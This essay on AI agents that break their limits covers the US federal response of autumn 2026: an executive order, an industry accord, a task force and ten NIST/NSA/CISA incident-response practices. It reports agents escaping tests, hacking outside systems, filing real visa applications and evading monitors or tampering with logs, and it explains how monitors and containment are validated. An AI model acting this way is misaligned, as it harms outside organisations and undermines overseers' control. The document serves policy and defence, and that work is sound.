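OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the computers around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is encouraging, but a low rate can still produce many incidents. In a hypothetical case where one agent in 50 broke its limits in testing and one in 5,000 did so in public use, a company whose customers set a million comparable tasks a day would have 200 incidents a day. The real number should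 be far lower because most customers' tasks are unlike a hacking test, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

The visa case is probably the most relevant to agents in ordinary use. A web page failed to load and the agent kept going, which required no hacking skill or unusual test. Customers' agents encounter broken pages and missing permissions every day, and many of them hold real passwords and have legitimate reasons to use the internet. An organisation that buys an agent should therefore test how the agent behaves when it cannot finish a task, as well as how well it performs when everything works. The organisation should also give the agent an acceptable way to stop and ask for help.

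Organisations that use no AI need a plan too. A city benefits office with a public claims form could receive 20 false claims from somebody else's agent, just as the State Department received 20 visa applications. The office would need a way to find all the claims from the same source, set them aside before caseworkers act on them, and contact the company responsible. It should also publish an address where a developer can report such a mistake, and have someone read the messages.

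## The federal response of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Within hours he signed an executive order renaming the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). He also signed a safety accord with executives of six companies. Over the next two and a half weeks, his administration set up a task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and published ten practices for handling agents that break their limits, though very little of the federal response has the force of law.

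### The accord and the new name

The accord fills one page, with the signatures on a second. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
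2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which took part in CISA's first AI exercise, did not sign. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

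These four layers determine who checks whom, but a company could have all of them and still not have decided who may stop a test on a weekend, or whom to call when one of its agents turns up on someone else's server. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

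The executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. One reason, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that the old name implied tools that merely copy human thinking. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, for now, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new definition could matter more than the new name because it might change which systems a law covers.

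### A task force with 120 days

In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, and two other officials, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor.

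After Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications during a test, the Force, in its first action, told developers to report such behaviour immediately and repair any harm. Gold called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

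The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

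Michael has the most practical assignment, which is to design a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He will have to decide which events developers must report, how many hours "immediately" allows, and who reads reports that arrive overnight or at weekends. A very short first report would suit such a tight deadline. Developers could name the system, state whether it is still running, list the organisations it has reached, and give the phone number of someone who can stop it. The state reporting forms leave out most of this information.

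He could also spare developers some duplicate reporting. If an agent broke into a Californian hospital's computer systems tomorrow and a patient died, its developer might report to the Force, to three federal agencies under the new practices, to the FBI and to California's emergency office. A single federal channel that forwarded each report would save engineers time during the emergency, though somebody would still have to decide which agency helps the hospital.

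### What is legally binding

| Measure | Whom it binds | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on terminology | Federal agencies, as far as existing law allows | The government deals with it internally |
| White House accord | Nobody in law | Bad publicity |
| The Force's demand for immediate disclosure | Nobody, unless another law already requires the report | Official displeasure, and perhaps lost government business |
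| The ten practices | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| California's reporting law | Developers of frontier models | For the largest developers, up to $1 million per violation |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Force's demand sounds more like an order than the accord does, but a task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. That takes Congress or an agency that already has authority over the subject. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

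The accord alone gives nobody outside the company a legal right to complain, but these promises can become enforceable indirectly. If a large developer includes the accord's four layers in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state can seek a penalty when the developer does not follow them. A customer can also put any of the ten practices into a contract.

### Control incidents and near-misses

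NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October, the day after the Force's meeting. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect government systems. NIST's contribution came from its AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

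The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and in doing so compromise limits that their operator set. Those limits may be policies, technical controls or security measures. They may be explicit or implicit, as long as the operator meant them to define the task or keep people in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

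A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or the information on it is the target, while a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, but the agencies also give examples that need not involve hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments. Under these definitions, some familiar cases would be classified roughly as follows.

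| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent escapes and reads files on its developer's own network | Yes | Yes |
| An agent tries to reach a forbidden website and a filter stops it | No, but probably a near-miss | Arguable |
| A practice form fails to load, so the agent submits the real one | Probably | Arguable |
| An agent with a $500 spending limit pays a $5,000 invoice | Yes, if the sum is significant | Not necessarily |
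| Hidden instructions in an email make an agent send out customer records | No | Yes |
| A criminal tells an agent to break into a company, and it does | No | Yes |
| The benefits assistant wrongly refuses widows | No | No |

The definition would cover some events much earlier than the state laws do. In the hospital example, the agent's use of an administrator's password would have met the definition at once, before any patient was hurt.

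Near-misses can also give warning before anything goes wrong. Suppose a network filter stops 99 of every 100 forbidden connections in staged tests and blocks 33 a month in ordinary use. About one attempt should then get through every three months. A company that recorded only successful escapes might take a year to discover this rate.

The agencies do not count prompt injection as a control incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, and they treat a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After an injection, investigators can trace the attacker, block the source and warn other targets. A control incident has no attacker, so engineers have to work out why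 the agent went beyond its task and whether it would do so again.

Counting the two separately also helps the public tell whether a rise in a developer's control incidents came from less reliable agents or more active criminals.

In the first hour, responders often cannot tell whether an attacker manipulated the agent or it acted on its own. An agent that starts copying files at night looks the same whether it read a malicious email or chose the action itself. Some cases will be mixed, as when an attacker asks for one file and the agent breaks into a second system to get it. Staff should therefore stop the agent before they classify the event.

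The NSA helped write the joint document, but its own announcement of 20 October described control incidents differently, as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). The joint document includes escapes confined to the developer's own network, which might not meet the NSA's definition. The NSA also refers to the user instead of the operator, and the two can want different things. For example, an employee may be pleased when an agent gets round a security filter that the company wants enforced. Michael's reporting system will need a single definition, and the joint document's is better.

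### The ten practices by stage

| Stage | Practices | What they come to |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the readiness of staff and the organisation | Limit what agents can reach, and decide beforehand what counts as an incident |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Watch the agents, and check that the watching works |
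| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Establish what the agents did, and stop them |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Do not restart with the same weakness |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the people who need to know |

This order resembles NIST's 2012 response cycle, which NIST stopped using as the organising scheme in its 2025 guidance. The agencies still build on the 2025 guidance and label most of the detailed steps with codes from the Cybersecurity Framework.

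Much of the first practice, preparation, is ordinary security applied strictly. Agents should have access only to what a task needs, and should reach the network through a monitored gateway, preferably one that allows only listed addresses. Developers should discard each computing environment after one use and limit communication between agents to intended channels. The last two steps would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to set up their message board.

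Other steps have no close counterpart in older guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to give each agent clear instructions on the scope of its task and its limits, which a security team would not normally do for an intruder. It is the only one of the practice's ten steps that doesn't refer to existing security guidance. The agencies also single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. They tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. An ordinary company can sometimes postpone fixing a minor flaw because attackers may not notice it, but a developer running thousands of capable agents inside its own network should assume that at least one agent will find it.

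A developer should write a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, and have software enforce it automatically. The developer should also test its controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The agencies would allow AI testers only where a tester that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems.

Under the second practice, developers set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, hold drills, work with independent evaluators, and give outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies do not supply a severity scale but list one as future work. Until a common scale exists, two developers could score the same escape quite differently.

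**Detect.** The fourth practice must account for agents that may be able to disable the monitor or learn what it ignores. Engineers can validate a monitor by staging incidents. If they plant 100 staged escapes among their test runs, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 40 real ones, it has probably missed about ten more real ones. This estimate holds only if the staged escapes resemble the real ones. Testing only with hacking attempts would give little evidence of whether the monitor could notice an agent filling in a visa form.

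Hoefer explains that, to respond to incidents, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, and keep logs that resist tampering. An agent that gains administrator control of a server may be able to change the records of how it got there, so the logs should be stored where the agent cannot write to them.

The agencies number evidence before shutdown, but they want organisations to use the practices continuously throughout an incident, not in a strict sequence. If logging is automatic, the team can stop the agent at once and lose very little evidence.

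**Recover.** The seventh practice requires a company to show that its containment works before agents resume work. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it had solved the underlying problem. The root-cause analysis and after-action report that the agencies ask for should make this mistake less likely.

Reporting is a separate stage in the federal guidance, whereas most cyber guidance treats it as part of responding. Companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and publish what they can. The agencies invite reports of both incidents and near-misses through channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. As written, this covers more than the state laws, which do not require developers to warn victims or report near-misses.

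### From the laboratory to a city office

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes particular concern about models that developers have not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, but the NSA's announcement encouraged all organisations that use SI to adopt them.

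Suppose the city replaces its benefits assistant with an agent that can complete and submit claims. Some of the practices fit easily:

- The agent can open only the claims system and two government websites.
- Its instructions tell it to stop and alert a caseworker if a form fails to load.
- It can save a draft but cannot submit a claim until the resident confirms it.
- Any submission without that confirmation counts as a control incident, and the duty manager suspends the agent.
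- The city publishes an address where other offices can report claims that look wrong.

The city could set up all five practices without understanding how the model works. But a city cannot stop a supplier's model from copying its own weights, and it can monitor the agent's reasoning only if the developer makes that reasoning available. The city would do better to ask the developer for evidence of those controls than to attempt them itself.

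The practices would not help with the city's earlier error over widows' pensions, because the assistant broke no limit.

### What the May workshop found

NIST has taken a wider view of incident management. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, announced Internal Report 8621 on the workshop NIST held on 14 May. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, so the misread pension rule falls within its scope.

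Participants discussed current practice, existing guidance, gaps in preparedness and response, and who should do what. The work NIST plans as a result indicates where the gaps are:

| Gap | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Response guidance written mainly for attacks by outsiders | Update NIST's cybersecurity incident guidance, including SP 800-61 |
| Developers unready for incidents in their own models | Explore new resources for them |
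| Too little useful evidence after a failure | Work on monitoring and evidence collection |
| Organisations learning separately from similar incidents | Work on sharing information |
| Unclear division of labour | Clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users |

In May, Raunak and Cihon had asked participants whether existing guidance was sufficient. NIST's plans imply that it was only partly sufficient, even though the agency had revised SP 800-61 just the year before.

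Of the five, the division of labour would probably help deployers most, because a standard description of what developers and deployers must tell each other would save thousands of small organisations from negotiating their own. NIST's bulletin gives no date for any of this work, so deployers should not wait for it before writing their contracts.

### Who else reads a frank report

Incident reports are useful beyond the officials who receive them. Hoefer points out that evaluators could test for behaviour that has occurred, standards bodies could see which precautions work, and insurers could learn which controls reduce risk. Courts could use a body of reports to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, a prospect that worries companies.

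Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies a clinic's patient records. The developer's report might say:

On Saturday the on-call engineer saw the agent scanning the clinic's network, thought this was part of the exercise, and let the test continue.

Another developer could act on this immediately by changing what its staff do when they see a scan. A patient's lawyer would quote it in a lawsuit because it shows what the company knew on Saturday. If the developer feared the lawsuit more than it valued the lesson, it might instead write that "monitoring did not result in timely escalation", and readers would not learn what to change.

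Companies can therefore reasonably argue that candid reporting needs protection. But the patients can reasonably argue that they should be able to use the report in court, because they cannot see the developer's systems and it may be the best account of how strangers got their medical records. If companies could keep embarrassing facts out of court by reporting them, the worst-run companies would benefit most.

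A workable compromise is to keep the company's report to the government out of court but let plaintiffs obtain the facts behind it. American law treats air crashes similarly. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but injured passengers can still question witnesses and obtain the airline's records. The patients could likewise demand the developer's logs and question the engineer, but could not quote what the company wrote for the government. This would work only if companies had to keep their logs, which no federal rule yet requires of AI developers in general.

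Existing protections are a poor fit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would probably protect the network addresses in the clinic case but probably not the sentence about the engineer, which is more useful for preventing another escape.

In November, the government moved to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. Such relief removes one reason to stay silent, but companies could still be sued, and a federal regulator's leniency does not by itself stop a state attorney general from enforcing state law. The relief would do the most good if companies qualified only by reporting promptly, keeping their evidence and warning the people affected. Otherwise, a developer could gain protection by reporting to the federal government without warning the clinic affected by the incident.

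### The case for cooperation, and its critics

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and, according to Basu, vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the White House that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned".

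There is also a practical case for this, because the companies have the logs, the engineers and the only working knowledge of their newest models. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. Methods are also changing quickly, and according to the document setting out the ten practices, new technical solutions are expected to keep changing the details. A regulation that required today's controls could be out of date before it took effect, whereas agencies can revise a voluntary document in weeks.

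The risk that rules will go out of date as the technology changes is a good reason to let engineers decide how to design monitors and sandboxes, but a much weaker reason to leave notification voluntary. A duty to warn a company that an agent has entered its systems would not go out of date. Self-policing also depends on executives listening to their staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

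Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is slightly too harsh, since the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from outsiders. But the agencies wrote the guidance for companies that run agents. It gives no instructions to affected companies, which needed them just as much in the summer.

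An organisation that finds an unknown agent in its systems has to discover whose it is, get it stopped, and learn what it took. It will want the developer's logs, proof that the developer has deleted any copied data, and someone to pay for the clean-up. A small clinic may not suspect an AI agent, because a break-in by an agent looks much like one by a person. CISA could publish a two-page guide for victims fairly quickly, with a number to call and a list of what to request. Making the developer answer those requests would take a law or a contract.

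CAISSI's independence is another concern. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

A close connection makes sense because, in an emergency, the people who understand a model should be able to reach the president's advisers within minutes. Wasil and colleagues proposed an office partly for that purpose. But CAISSI also tests companies' models and helps write the guidance on their failures. The White House has political reasons to want favourable results for an industry it champions, and could have political reasons to want unfavourable ones for a company it dislikes. An informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to find out who asked for what. CAISSI could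 keep its urgent line to the White House and still protect its findings, for instance by publishing test results on a fixed timetable and recording any request to change them.

### Warnings across borders

An AI agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a server in Shanghai as easily as one in Sacramento. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers, perhaps into a hospital or a power company, and might reasonably mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick message to them could prevent that misunderstanding.

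After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

Either government could use the channel to describe a real spying operation as an agent that got out of control, so the other would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. Those records might also expose how a company trains its models or where a hospital's defences are weak. The two governments could instead agree in advance to exchange a few facts, including the addresses the agent used, the time it stopped and the name of a technical contact. That would be enough to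 start containing the damage, even if neither side fully believed the other's explanation.

A separate group of countries and companies has promised to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate".

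A deadline would matter less if the signatories agreed on what to send and kept someone on duty to read it. The gaps in membership are harder to fix. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta both had agents escape from tests in the summer. If another agent escaped at either company, the Paris signatories would have to hear about it some other way.
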